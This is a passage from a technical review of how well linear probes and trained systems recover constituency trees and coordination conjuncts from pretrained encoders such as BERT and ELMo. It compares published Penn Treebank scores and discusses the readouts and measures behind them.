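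The parser fine-tunes BERT and passes its vectors through two more self-attention layers. Kitaev and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem redundant, because BERT already consists of such layers, but accuracy fell when they fed BERT's vectors directly to the span classifier. They note that, unlike BERT's own layers, the new ones work on whole words instead of word pieces, use a modified form of self-attention, and start from random weights.

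They don't report how much accuracy fell. Vilares and colleagues gained only 0.2 points by adding a BiLSTM to fine-tuned BERT, so the effect may be small. The two experiments also use different readouts. A span classifier that receives only the difference between two vectors may need those vectors to be processed more beforehand than a classifier that labels single words does.

With BERT-large, the parser scored 95.59 on the Penn Treebank test set. An ensemble of four scored 95.77, which Vilares and colleagues round to 95.8 and cite as this parser's score. On the development set, the parser scored 93.61 without pretraining, 95.21 with ELMo and 95.70 with BERT-large. Pretraining with BERT-large therefore removes only about a third of the parser's errors, whereas the score of Vilares and colleagues' linear probe rises from 33 with random vectors to 78 with BERT-base.

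Kitaev and colleagues also trained an English parser on top of a BERT pretrained on the Chinese Wikipedia. It reached 93.57, almost the same score as the parser without pretraining. The Chinese BERT had learned little about English grammar, but its vocabulary included all the English letters, so the parser could still identify the words. Like the BiLSTM on random vectors, the parser learned syntax from task training.

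### Constituency parsing with current language models

Most of the 2025 and 2026 results discussed here come from models trained or prompted to produce trees. None comes from a linear probe for whole constituency trees on a frozen current language model. The table compares some of these results with those of older systems, all as F1 on the Penn Treebank test set.

| System | What it learns from the treebank | F1 |
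|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT-base, Vilares and colleagues | Linear classifier | 78.2 |
| Fine-tuned BERT-base, Vilares and colleagues | Encoder and linear classifier | 93.5 |
| BERT-large parser, Kitaev and colleagues | Encoder, extra layers and span classifier | 95.59 |
| BART-large, 2026 | Whole model | 96.24 |
| Best task-specific parser, with XLNet-large | Whole model | 96.40 |
| GPT-4, 2025 | Five examples in the prompt | 73.4 |
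| GPT-4 with self-correction, 2025 | Examples chosen from the treebank | 83.5 |

The BART result is from Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid (2026), in *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing*. BART is a pretrained model with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes text. They fine-tuned it to copy the sentence while inserting symbols that open and close constituents. For "The dog chased a cat", one version of the output would be:

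open-S open-NP The dog close open-VP chased open-NP a cat close close close

The model uses no parsing algorithm and isn't constrained to output a valid tree. It still did better than task-specific parsers built on BERT and came within 0.2 points of the best parser in the comparison.

The score depended somewhat on how the tree was written, and the best version puts each constituent's label after its first part instead of before it. A version that puts the label at the end of the constituent scored 95.36 with the same model and did especially badly on constituents of more than nine words. In that version, the symbol that closes a constituent must specify how many parts it has, and symbols for large numbers of parts are rare in the training data. Early mistakes can also affect everything the model writes afterwards.

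Some constituents are discontinuous. In "What should I do?", some treebanks treat "What" and "do" as one verb phrase, interrupted by "should I". Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid's method beat the task-specific parsers on an English treebank annotated in this way. On two German treebanks, where such interruptions are more common, it scored below the strongest task-specific parsers.

Researchers also still write trees as word labels. *Bringing Emerging Architectures to Sequence Labeling in NLP* (Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) tested newer network designs on labelling tasks that include parsing. A two-way xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, generally beat the older BiLSTM but did worse than pretrained transformers. State-space models, an alternative to transformers, did worse than the baseline. Only a different training method, in which a second network learns to spot wrong labels, matched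 or beat the usual fine-tuned transformer.

Left-to-right models can also parse well if they are trained on text paired with trees. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) evaluates recurrent neural network grammars, language models that generate a sentence together with its tree. They scored between 85 and 92 on the Penn Treebank test set, depending on their training text and the order in which they build the tree. Their training trees came from an automatic parser by Kitaev and Klein, which scores about 95.

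Prompted models do much worse. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers*, gave several language models five example sentences with their trees and asked for the tree of a new sentence. Llama 3 8B scored 11.6, Llama 3 70B 47.9, GPT-3.5 66.6 and GPT-4 73.4. A conventional parser scored 95.8 on the same test set. The language models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

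GPT-4 scores lower than a linear probe on frozen BERT-base, a much smaller model from 2018. But the probe learned the treebank's conventions from tens of thousands of sentences, while GPT-4 was given only five. Many of these conventions are hard to guess. Someone who understands "The dog chased a cat" might group it as "The dog", "chased" and "a cat", without a verb phrase around the last two. Zhang and colleagues found that language models often produce trees that are flatter than the correct ones in this way. GPT-4's recall of 70 was lower than its precision of 77, which fits with leaving constituents out. The models also added, dropped or changed words.

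Zhang and colleagues then had the models correct their own trees in two steps. First, a program checked whether the tree contained exactly the words of the sentence and gave the model a hint if it did not. Then the program looked for constituents whose parts never occur in that combination in the training trees, searched the treebank for similar combinations that do occur, and added examples of them to the prompt. GPT-4's score rose to 83.5 and Llama 3 8B's to 33.3. With randomly chosen examples instead, GPT-4 scored 75.2, so most of its improvement came from having relevant examples.

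The gap between prompted and trained systems remains on other kinds of text. On 1,000 sentences of dialogue, forum posts, law, literature and reviews, GPT-4 scored 65.0, or 74.3 with self-correction, while a parser trained only on news text scored 87.4. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) also reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did poorly on all five kinds of text, and that some of their output was not a valid tree. In the same paper, a parser trained with sentences generated by a language model did better, reaching an average F1 of 88.5.

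## Conjunct identification: the sharpest failure

The conjuncts of a coordination are the phrases that a word like "and" joins. Liu and colleagues tried stronger readouts of ELMo's frozen vectors on four tasks, and conjunct identification improved the most. Its F1 rose from 38.72 with the linear probe to 87.07 with their largest readout. They concluded that pretrained encoders do not capture the information the task requires. They may be right, but the scores alone aren't enough to show it, because the readouts differ in more than one way.

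### Coordination in the Penn Treebank

In "Alice and Bob traveled to Mars", the coordinator "and" joins the conjuncts "Alice" and "Bob" (Ficler and Goldberg, 2016, *Coordination Annotation Extension in the Penn Tree Bank*). Other coordinators include "or", "but" and "nor". A conjunct can be a single preposition, a noun phrase or an entire clause, and the conjuncts of one coordination can be of different types, as in "tomorrow or in the next decade". Ficler and Goldberg found coordination in 38.8% of the treebank's sentences.

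The original treebank often did not mark where the conjuncts were. Its guidelines left many noun phrases flat, so in "chairman and chief executive officer" nothing in the tree grouped the last three words. Ficler and Goldberg counted 4,759 flat noun phrases with a coordination.

The original trees also did not distinguish conjuncts from other parts of a coordinated phrase. In "Venus's density and mean temperature", for example, "Venus's" modifies both conjuncts but belongs to neither, and in "both Alice and Bob", "both" only marks the coordination. The position and type of a phrase do not determine whether it is a conjunct. The opening phrase is a conjunct in "in the open market, in private transactions or otherwise", but not in a sentence that opens with "According to Fred Demler" and then joins two clauses. The original trees represent both cases in the same way.

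Ficler and Goldberg labelled the role of each part of a coordination phrase. They marked 24,450 coordination phrases, 52,512 conjuncts and 3,372 shared modifiers or arguments. Automatic rules handled the simple cases, and a trained annotator marked the conjuncts in the rest. When a second linguist annotated 1,000 of the harder phrases, the two agreed on all the conjuncts in 92.8% of cases, and in 98.1% after revision. The remaining disagreements were over ambiguous phrases. In "potato salad, baked beans and pudding, plus coffee or iced tea", one took the last conjunct to be "pudding" and the other "pudding, plus coffee or iced tea".

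Convention determines some conjunct boundaries. In a phrase that begins "The economic loss, jobs lost, anguish", the annotator treated "The" as shared by all the nouns, while the treebank made it part of the first conjunct. Ficler and Goldberg followed the treebank in such cases, which made up about 5% of the coordinations with internal structure. A probe has to learn this convention along with the grammar.

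Coordination is also hard for parsers. Ficler and Goldberg trained the Berkeley parser, a leading pre-neural system, on the new labels. In the treebank's development section, it found 1,405 of 1,794 conjuncts (78%) with the right boundaries and role. It got the boundaries of 200 others wrong, and found another 184 as phrases without labelling them as conjuncts.

### The probing task and its scores

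Liu and colleagues built their task from this data. They trained and tested only on sentences that contain a coordination. If they kept the usual split of the treebank, that leaves roughly 15,000 training sentences. The probe receives one word's vector at a time and predicts whether the word belongs to a conjunct.

They list the task among those that use BIO or IO labels but don't say which they used for conjuncts. The choice should matter little, because a comma or a coordinator nearly always separates neighbouring conjuncts. They don't name the measure either, but it is almost certainly F1, probably over whole conjuncts, as in named entity recognition. It cannot be the percentage of words labelled correctly, because GloVe scores 10.53, and giving every word the most common of three labels would get at least a third of them right.

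| Frozen vectors | Layer 0 | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | | 10.53 (only layer) | |
| OpenAI transformer | 16.84 | 33.06 (layer 8) | 25.19 |
| ELMo | 15.59 | 38.72 (layer 1) | 29.08 |
| BERT-base | 16.24 | 43.93 (layer 9) | 39.34 |
| BERT-large | 16.65 | 47.76 (layer 17) | 34.38 |

The best layer of BERT-large scores 37 points above GloVe on conjunct identification, so context clearly helps. A better encoder also helps, since BERT-large outscores ELMo by nine points on this task, compared with 0.4 points on great-grandparent labels. Even so, BERT-large probably misses about half of the conjuncts. A weighted average of all its layers scores 45.94, slightly below its best single layer.

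The conjunct identification score depends heavily on the layer. In BERT-large it rises from 35.04 at layer 13 to 47.76 at layer 17, while part-of-speech accuracy barely changes. Layer 17 is also the best layer for predicting whether one word depends on another in the Penn Treebank, and in BERT-base layer 9 is best for both tasks. Conjuncts may therefore become recoverable at about the same depth as dependencies between words. This is only weak evidence, because several other tasks peak within a layer or two.

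The OpenAI transformer is causal, so its representation of a first conjunct cannot use the coordinator that follows, yet it trails ELMo by less than six points. Being causal explains only a small part of its failure. About 47% of conjuncts in Ficler and Goldberg's data come first in their coordination. A probe that missed all of these but found every other conjunct, with no false positives, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 53%, for an F1 of about 70, more than twice the OpenAI transformer's score.

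Liu and colleagues then trained larger readouts on ELMo and again took the best layer for each.

| Readout on frozen ELMo | F1 on conjuncts | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 38.72 | |
| MLP probe | 55.09 | 16.4 |
| One-way LSTM, then linear | 78.21 | 23.1 |
| Two-layer two-way LSTM, then MLP | 87.07 | 8.9 |

The LSTM beat an MLP of nearly the same size by 23 points on conjunct identification, but by only six on great-grandparent labels, 1.5 on grammatical errors and 0.9 on names.

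### Why a word-by-word readout struggles

The label of a word in a coordination can depend on words far away. Consider two phrases that begin with the same six words:

| Word | "... and his lawyer" | "... and the insurer" |
|---|---|---|
| the | B | O |
| chairman | I | O |
| of | I | O |
| the | I | B |
| bank | I | I |
| and | O | O |
| his / the | B | B |
| lawyer / insurer | I | I |

In the first phrase, the first conjunct is "the chairman of the bank", because a lawyer is a person, like a chairman, and "his" most naturally refers to the chairman. In the second phrase, the first conjunct is probably "the bank", because an insurer is a company, like a bank. Four labels differ between the two phrases, all on words that come before the wording differs.

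To identify the correct conjunct, a reader compares the noun after "and" with the nouns before it. This works because, as *Improving a Strong Neural Parser with Conjunction-Specific Features* (2017) notes, conjuncts tend to be related in meaning and often have a similar structure. Since similarity depends on both phrases, a linear probe on the vector for "chairman" can detect it only if the encoder has already compared the two phrases and stored the result in that vector. Supertags also depend on other words, but they describe a word's own place in the sentence, which an encoder is more likely to represent in that word's vector.

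Small errors also add up over a long span. Suppose a probe labels each word correctly 95% of the time, independently of the other words. It gets both words of a two-word name right 90% of the time, but all the words of an eight-word conjunct only 66% of the time. Raising the accuracy per word to 97% would raise the second figure to 78%. The effect is weaker in practice because errors are not independent, and a probe that mislabels one word will often mislabel the next. But conjuncts can be whole clauses, such as "dissent rose to unprecedented heights", so some of the large differences between readouts probably come from fairly small differences in accuracy per word.

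The MLP has the same limitation because it also labels each word separately. An LSTM does not choose its labels jointly either, but its running summary can record that a conjunct has begun, which helps keep the labels consistent until the conjunct ends.

Coordinations can also be nested. Ficler and Goldberg give the example "among his fellow students and, more important, among his officers and instructors". "Officers" is a conjunct, joined to "instructors", and is also part of a longer conjunct that begins with "among". With one label per word, "officers" would have to be both the beginning of one conjunct and the inside of another, and the second "and" would have to be both inside and outside, so the scheme must drop one of the two coordinations. Liu and colleagues don't explain which one they keep, but either way the probe has to learn from single vectors which level to label.

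Finally, pretraining may only weakly encourage an encoder to mark these boundaries. Working out where the first conjunct starts does help a model predict some verbs. "The chairman of the bank and his lawyer" takes "were", while "The chairman of the bank and the insurer", on its likelier reading, takes "was". But the prediction requires this information at the verb, and the vector for "chairman" does not have to contain it.

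In other cases the boundary hardly affects any later word. For example, Ficler and Goldberg's annotations of "some Japanese government officials and businessmen" differed from earlier ones over what "Japanese" modifies, but whether the businessmen are Japanese will rarely change what comes next. BERT-large's 13-point drop between layer 17 and its last layer fits this explanation, since the upper layers specialise in predicting words. This is weak evidence, however, because the score for names also drops by almost ten points over the same layers.

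### Does the LSTM's lead show that the information is missing?

The LSTM improved on the linear probe by more than twice as much as the MLP did. Liu and colleagues infer that the information was not in ELMo's vectors and that the LSTM learned to compute it.

But the LSTM also draws on the vectors of earlier words, so it could also lead if the information were in the frozen vectors but spread over several of them. Suppose ELMo's vector for "chairman" indicated that it was near the start of a long conjunct, and the vectors for "of" and "the" did not. The LSTM could carry that information forward to the next words, but the MLP could not use it for those words.

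The LSTM's score suggests that ELMo contributed something. A left-to-right LSTM labels the first conjunct before it reaches the coordinator, so it can detect the coordination only through the frozen vectors, which ELMo computes using context from both directions, or through words like "both". Such words are too rare to explain much, since Ficler and Goldberg marked only 522 in 24,450 coordinations.

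An F1 of 78.21 requires a recall of at least 64%, even with perfect precision. If the test data resembles the treebank as a whole and the score is F1 over conjuncts, finding every later conjunct but no first conjuncts would give a recall of only 53%, so the LSTM must have found some first conjuncts. If its precision and recall were equal, it found at least half of the first conjuncts.

ELMo's vectors therefore contain some information about the upcoming coordination, though it may be quite basic. Part of ELMo processes the text backwards, so the vector for "bank" may encode only that the next word is "and". The LSTM would still have to determine which earlier words belong to the conjunct, and it labels those words before it reaches "and".

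But a context layer can also learn a good deal of syntax from labelled sentences alone, as the two-way LSTM on random vectors did with constituents. Liu and colleagues don't report their LSTM's score on GloVe or random vectors, so we don't know how much of the 78.21 comes from ELMo's pretraining.

A better test would give a linear probe a second vector without giving it a sequence network. The natural choice is the coordinator's vector, combined in the way that Liu and colleagues combine two words in their other tasks:

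[w, c, w ⊙ c]

Here w is the word's vector and c is the coordinator's. The probe would predict whether the word belongs to one of the coordinator's conjuncts. With ELMo's 1,024 numbers per vector and three labels, the probe would have about 9,200 weights, while the MLP has more than a million, so the probe would have much less capacity to learn the task by itself. It would also solve nesting, because "officers" would receive one label for each "and".

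If this probe scored close to the LSTM, the information would have been in the frozen vectors, spread over at least two of them. A score near the MLP's would support Liu and colleagues' conclusion but not prove it, since the information might be in a third word's vector or in a non-linear form.

The test needs a control because the coordinator's vector also identifies the coordinator and perhaps encodes its distance from the word. Either could raise the score without any information about the conjuncts. When Arps and colleagues gave their probe a second word's vector, some of the gain probably came from identifying the pair of words. A fair baseline would include the coordinator's static vector and its distance from the word. Only the gain beyond this baseline would come from what the encoder had computed about the coordination, which is what conditional probing measures.

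A second experiment, adding a conditional random field on top of the linear probe, could test whether the failure comes from inconsistent labels or missing information. On names, this change seems to close more than half of the gap to the best earlier system. The gain could be larger for conjuncts because their spans are longer, but it could be small if none of the vectors encode where the conjunct begins, since consistent labels would not help in that case.

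Some published probes come close to the two-vector test. Liu and colleagues use Universal Dependencies annotation for their word-pair tasks. Its *conj* relation links the first conjunct to each of the others, such as "big" to "honest" in "Bill is big and honest". In the phrases above, it would link "chairman" to "lawyer" but "bank" to "insurer", so recognising the correct link would show which noun heads the first conjunct.

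The linear two-word probe does almost as well on ELMo's vectors as on BERT-large's, but Liu and colleagues report only averages over all link types, not a separate score for *conj*. Choosing "chairman" over "bank" as the partner of "lawyer" is also harder than rejecting most of the random pairs in their test. The link joins only two words, so the probe would still have to find where the phrases around them begin and end.

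*What do you learn from context?* (2019) uses a probe that receives whole spans and only has to label them. A version for conjuncts would take a candidate span and predict whether it is a conjunct. It would test whether the vectors help to recognise a conjunct whose boundaries are given, but not whether they help to find those boundaries, which is what makes the original task hard. Systems built to identify conjuncts often start from the coordinator. *CoRec* (2023), for example, identifies the coordinator first and then detects the boundaries of the conjuncts.

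### Do language models treat a coordinated phrase as a unit?

A language model's predictions can also show what it has learned about coordination. An, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models*, used subject-verb agreement. "The star" takes "is", but "the star and the moon" takes "are", because the whole phrase is plural even though each noun is singular. A model that chooses "are" for the right reason must represent the phrase as plural.

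They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word after the preceding ones:

S(xᵢ) = −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A less expected word has a higher surprisal, so subtracting the surprisal of "are" from that of "is" measures how strongly a model prefers the plural. A positive result means it prefers the plural. An and colleagues tested five English and four French recurrent networks, trained on between half a million and 800 million words. Some also learned to build phrase-structure trees.

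All the models handled number correctly after single nouns. With two English nouns joined by "and", the correct verb is always plural, but most of the models often preferred the singular:

| Beginning of the sentence | English models that preferred "are" |
|---|---|
| The doors and the windows | All five |
| The door and the windows | All five |
| The doors and the window | Two |
| The door and the window | One |

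An and colleagues conclude that the models add up the grammatical number of each noun, with more weight on the second, instead of applying the rule that "and" makes a phrase plural. A lack of examples probably doesn't explain the failure in the last row. Three of the five models were trained on the Penn Treebank, where 213 of the 220 subjects made of two singular nouns joined by "and" take a plural verb. The French models did better, with only one failing to prefer the plural after two singular nouns.

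The next experiment tested whether the models predict a plural verb after any two nouns joined by "and". In "I think that the door and the window", the two nouns together are the subject of the next verb. In "I fixed the door and the window", the door is the object of "fixed", so if a verb follows, "the window" must be the subject of a new clause, as in "I fixed the door and the window is still broken". After beginnings of the second kind, all the models preferred a plural verb when the second noun was plural, and all but one of the French models reliably preferred a singular verb when the second noun was singular.

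An and colleagues take this as evidence that the models interpret the same words as a coordinated phrase or as the start of a new clause, depending on the verb before them. The evidence is good for French, where three of the four models preferred the plural in every sentence of the first kind and switched to the singular where the second kind required it. It is weaker for English, because a model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would pass the test with "fixed", and most of the English models did not prefer the plural after two singular nouns in either kind of sentence.

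The models failed completely in the other direction. After "What are the door", the plural verb and singular noun mean the sentence can only continue correctly with something like "and the window doing". None of the models gave "and" a higher probability there than after "What is the door", where "and" is ungrammatical. French gender agreement was also difficult. An adjective describing a masculine and a feminine noun joined by *et* must be masculine, but only the model with the most training text distinguished between the combinations at all. When the masculine noun came first, it showed no clear preference.

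An and colleagues also trained, on 38,546 treebank sentences, two copies of a network that generates sentences with their trees. One copy used the original trees, and the other used Ficler and Goldberg's labels for coordinated noun phrases, which mark the conjuncts. The labels made the model prefer plural verbs more often and depend less on each noun's number, but it still added up the two nouns' separate effects. Training on conjunct boundaries was evidently not enough for this network to learn the rule.

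These results fit the idea that pretraining rewards only part of what the conjunct task requires. A model can choose most verbs correctly from the nearest noun, without identifying exact conjunct boundaries. However, An and colleagues tested recurrent networks from 2019 or earlier, not ELMo or BERT, so their results do not directly explain those encoders' probe scores.

### Encoders trained only to find conjuncts

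Conjunct identification was also the worst preparation for other tasks among the eleven labelled tasks on which Liu and colleagues pretrained ELMo's architecture from scratch. The vectors from the first contextual layer averaged 49.93 over the target tasks, below the 60.55 of GloVe's static vectors. The scores on single tasks show what the network kept:

| Frozen vectors | Average | Part of speech, web text | Names | Whether two words are linked, web text |
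|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained ELMo, layer 0 | 52.14 | 77.05 | 24.71 | 73.75 |
| Trained on conjuncts, layer 1 | 49.93 | 64.95 | 37.61 | 80.84 |
| GloVe | 60.55 | 83.93 | 53.22 | 73.94 |
| Trained on supertags, layer 1 | 64.45 | 88.02 | 44.01 | 84.93 |

A network trained to identify conjuncts predicted parts of speech less accurately than the lowest layer of an untrained network. But it beat GloVe by seven points at predicting whether one word depends on another, so it had learned something about syntax. It had apparently discarded much of the information that distinguishes one word from another, since its task has only two or three labels and doesn't require that information.

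The other results support this explanation. With all the layers mixed, the three worst of the eleven training tasks were conjunct identification and the two tasks with yes-or-no answers about pairs of words. Training to name the type of link between the same kinds of pairs, which requires many more labels, gave much better results. The amount of data may matter too. Liu and colleagues write that all the encoders were trained on the same text, but they trained their conjunct probes only on sentences with a coordination. If they also did this for the conjunct encoder, it learned from about two fifths as many sentences as the others.

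A low average here therefore shows that an encoder can learn to find conjuncts without representing much else about the words, not that conjuncts involve little grammar. Liu and colleagues did not include conjunct identification among the target tasks, so it is also unclear whether training an encoder on a related task, such as supertagging, would make conjuncts easier for a linear probe to find than training it on word prediction does.

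## Models built to find conjuncts, and what they add

Liu and colleagues' best single-layer linear probe, trained on frozen BERT-large vectors, scored 48 on conjuncts. Systems built for the task do much better. They give their classifiers information that one word's frozen vector lacks. The later ones also train the encoder, and that training seems to matter more than the added information.

### Comparing candidate phrases

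Ficler and Goldberg, who labelled the treebank's conjuncts, also built a system to find them, described in *A Neural Network for Coordination Boundary Prediction* (2016). They trained it on the treebank alone, with no pretrained language model. For each "and", "or", "but" or "nor", it returns the two conjuncts nearest to the word, or nothing if the word joins no phrases. In "visit Minnesota, New York and North Dakota", the right answer is "New York" and "North Dakota".

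The system works in three steps:

1. A two-way LSTM with a simple classifier on top decides whether the word is a coordinator. This step is nearly solved, with an F1 of 99.2.
2. The Berkeley parser proposes phrases on either side of the coordinator, and every pair of them becomes a candidate. There are about six pairs per coordinator, and on the development data they include the correct one 94% of the time.
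3. A network scores each pair, and the highest score wins.

The score depends mainly on two properties of coordination. One is that conjuncts tend to resemble each other. An LSTM turns each phrase into a single vector, and the network measures the distance between the two:

Sym(u, v) = ‖LSTM(u) − LSTM(v)‖

Here u and v are the two phrases, each a sequence with one vector per word. Each vector represents the labels between its word and the top of the parser's tree, not the word itself. "Cut their risks" and "take profits" can therefore be similar, as both are a verb followed by a noun phrase.

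The other property is that a sentence usually still makes sense if one conjunct replaces the whole coordination. In "Rudolph Agnew, 55 years old and former chairman of Consolidated Gold Fields", if the conjuncts were "55 years old" and "former chairman", the replacement would give "55 years old of Consolidated Gold Fields", which is nonsense. The network examines only the points where the replacement joins words that were apart before. It represents each point with one LSTM that runs forwards up to it and another that runs backwards to it from the end of the sentence, once with words and once with part-of-speech tags.

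Both cues depend on where the candidate phrases begin and end, so a classifier that receives only one word's vector cannot compute them itself.

The system's F1 on the Penn Treebank test set was 72.7, against 68.9 for the Berkeley parser and 68.8 for Zpar, another parser. On the development set, however, Zpar was slightly ahead (72.5 against 72.3). Ficler and Goldberg also tested each part of the score by itself on the development set:

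| Information used to rank the pairs | F1 |
|---|---|
| Replacement, with words | 56.9 |
| Resemblance | 67.1 |
| Replacement, with part-of-speech tags | 69.2 |
| The Berkeley parser's own ranking | 70.9 |
| All of these | 72.3 |

The two cues add only 1.4 points to the parser's ranking. Replacement with words is the weakest, perhaps because the treebank is too small to teach a network which word sequences are plausible. A pretrained language model would be much better at that.

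### What counts as a correct coordination

Later systems look for all the conjuncts of a coordination, and researchers score them in several ways. *Transition-based Bubble Parsing* (Shi and Lee, 2021) uses three measures. "Inner" checks the two conjuncts next to the coordinator, as Ficler and Goldberg did, "whole" checks only where the entire coordinated phrase begins and ends, and "exact" requires every conjunct to be right. Another option is to count each conjunct separately, as Liu and colleagues probably did.

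Suppose one system finds "New York" and "North Dakota" but misses "Minnesota", and another treats "Minnesota, New York" as a single conjunct:

| Prediction | Inner | Whole | Exact | F1 over single conjuncts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York / North Dakota | right | wrong | wrong | 80 |
| Minnesota, New York / North Dakota | wrong | right | wrong | 40 |

A score can depend more on the measure than on the system. On GENIA, a collection of biomedical abstracts, a 2017 system by Teranishi and colleagues has a recall of 66.3 for whole phrases and 55.2 for exact coordinations.

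Shi and Lee's own system is a parser that builds a dependency tree in which each coordination forms a "bubble", a unit that other words can attach to. In "hot coffee or tea and a bun", "hot" attaches to the bubble around "coffee or tea", so it describes both drinks but not the bun. The parser works through the sentence by opening, extending and closing bubbles. At each step, an MLP uses the vectors of the next unit (a word or a finished bubble) and of the last three units waiting to be attached to choose the next action.

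Shi and Lee tried giving the MLP fewer vectors. Without the final step that rechecks the edges of each bubble, exact F1 on the development set was 76.3 with all four vectors, 74.9 with three, 73.9 with two and 35.1 with one. The second vector adds far more than the third and fourth, which fits the idea that finding conjuncts requires information about two places in the sentence. But a parser with only one vector also lacks information about which phrase to attach, so some of the 39-point gain from the second vector has nothing to do with coordination.

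Finding which words a coordination links is easier than finding its boundaries. With BERT, the parser found the *conj* links between conjuncts with about 93% precision and recall, while its exact F1 for coordinations was 83.7. These scores count different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

### One row of labels per level of nesting

Open information extraction turns sentences into triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Rome; is known for; its rich history). In *OpenIE6*, Kolluru, Adlakha and colleagues (2020) built a system for this task with a separate conjunct finder, which they trained on the treebank with Ficler and Goldberg's labels.

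BERT first computes a vector for each word, and two more transformer layers process these vectors. A single classification layer then labels each word as part of a conjunct (CONJ), a coordinator (CC) or neither (N). This produces one row of labels, for coordinations at one level of nesting. The system adds a representation of the predicted labels to the vectors and passes them through the two layers again to produce the next row, up to three rows in all. For the phrase about coffee, the rows would be:

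| Row | hot | coffee | or | tea | and | a | bun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CONJ | CONJ | CONJ | CONJ | CC | CONJ | CONJ |
| 2 | N | CONJ | CC | CONJ | N | N | N |

"Coffee" belongs to a conjunct at both levels, so a single label per word is not enough. Labels in the second row can also depend on the first. Each label still comes from one word's vector, and the readout does not compare candidate phrases or rule out inconsistent labels. The model differs from a linear probe mainly in its vectors, which come from an encoder and extra layers trained to find conjuncts.

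Kolluru and colleagues compared their system with a 2019 one by Teranishi and colleagues, which scores possible conjunct boundaries relative to each coordinator and then uses a parsing algorithm to choose a consistent set. They also replaced that system's LSTM with BERT. All the scores are F1 on the Penn Treebank:

| Encoder | Teranishi and colleagues' 2019 system | Grid of labels |
|---|---|---|
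| LSTM | 75.5 | |
| BERT-base | 83.1 | 84.9 |
| BERT-large | 86.5 | 87.8 |

The grid with BERT-large is 12.3 points better than the earlier system as published. Using BERT-large in the earlier system accounts for 11 of those points, and changing the readout accounts for the other 1.3.

Pretrained vectors do not always help this much. Shi and Lee report that Teranishi and colleagues tried ELMo's vectors, apparently frozen, and that their system did not improve. This strengthens the suspicion that Liu and colleagues' largest readout on frozen ELMo learned much of the task from the treebank's labels. The evidence is indirect, since the system may have failed to improve for other reasons, such as its training settings.

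### Marking the coordinator before encoding

CoRec (2023) does not use a syntactic parser. Its developers argue that parsers are slow and make more mistakes on sentences with complex coordination. CoRec first finds the coordinators. For each coordinator in turn, it then inserts marker tokens around the word, runs the marked sentence through a trained BERT and detects the boundaries of its conjuncts.

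The markers can influence the vector of every word. The phrase "among his officers and instructors" is nested inside a longer coordination, and "officers" can have different vectors depending on whether the markers surround the inner "and" or the outer one. This lets the classifier stay simple, with no grid and no search over pairs of phrases, but each coordinator requires one more pass through BERT.

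Markers identify the coordinator before the encoder runs, whereas the two-vector probe proposed in the previous section would do so only afterward. Markers would probably be of little use with a frozen encoder, because it did not learn what they mean during pretraining.

This design suggests that marking the relevant coordinator matters more than a complex readout. The comparisons by Kolluru and colleagues suggest that a complex readout is unnecessary, but they don't show that marking the coordinator helps. With the same BERT, a plain layer over a grid does slightly better than a scorer with a parsing algorithm, even though the grid has no coordinator markers and the scorer rates boundaries relative to each coordinator. The high-scoring systems all use a BERT trained on the task.

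Markers should help most when a sentence has several coordinations to keep apart. Shi and Lee measured how often their parser got all the coordinations in a sentence right:

| Parser's encoder | One coordination with two conjuncts | All other sentences with coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way LSTM | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| BERT | 83.7% | 71.6% |

BERT helps far more on the complex sentences, but a 12-point gap remains, so markers have the most room to improve results there. A direct test would be to train the same BERT and simple classifier with and without markers, then compare the two versions on those sentences.

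### How far the scores compare with the probes'

The grid with trained BERT-large scored 40 points higher than the linear probe on the frozen model. Several things besides training differ between the two experiments:

- **Sentences.** Liu and colleagues used only sentences with a coordination. Ficler and Goldberg's system also has to recognise when a word like "and" joins nothing.
- **Spans.** The grid can label up to three levels of nesting, and the probe only one.
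- **Measure.** Kolluru and colleagues describe their score as F1 over conjuncts. But their figures for two earlier systems nearly match Shi and Lee's exact scores, so it may count whole coordinations instead.

Scores can differ considerably depending on whether they count single conjuncts or whole pairs. If a system gets 87% of conjuncts right and its errors are independent, it gets both conjuncts of a pair right only 76% of the time. So Liu and colleagues' largest readout on ELMo, which scores 87.07, is not necessarily better than Teranishi and colleagues' system, which scores 75.5.

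These differences are unlikely to explain the 40-point gap for BERT-large, because most of them make the probe's task easier or its measure more lenient. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a linear probe on the frozen encoder is clearly much worse at finding conjuncts than the same encoder with task training.

### Fine-tuned and prompted language models

The 87.8 from 2020 is the highest Penn Treebank score discussed here for a purpose-built system. The most recent comparison tests on patent claims instead. In *Coordinate Structure Extraction for Patent Claims Using Multilingual LLMs*, Ishimaru, Utsuro and Nagata (2026) fine-tuned open language models to reproduce a sentence with tags around its coordinators and conjuncts, which takes one step where CoRec needs two. They trained the models on data from English and Japanese treebanks and tested them on 100 claims in the two languages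 that annotators had tagged by hand.

On the English claims, the fine-tuned models beat both CoRec and GPT-5 by about two to three F1 points. One of the fine-tuned models, Gemma 3 4B, is small enough to run on a single graphics card. On the Japanese claims, the fine-tuned models beat GPT-5 by two to five points. Models trained on both languages did better than those trained on one.

As in constituency parsing, trained systems beat prompted ones at finding conjuncts, but by a much smaller margin. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may have closed the gap. A two-point lead on only 100 claims is also weak evidence about other kinds of text. A fine-tuned model that writes tags differs from CoRec in size, pretraining and output format, so its lead over CoRec does not show that marking the coordinator is unhelpful.

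### Whether finding conjuncts helps later tasks

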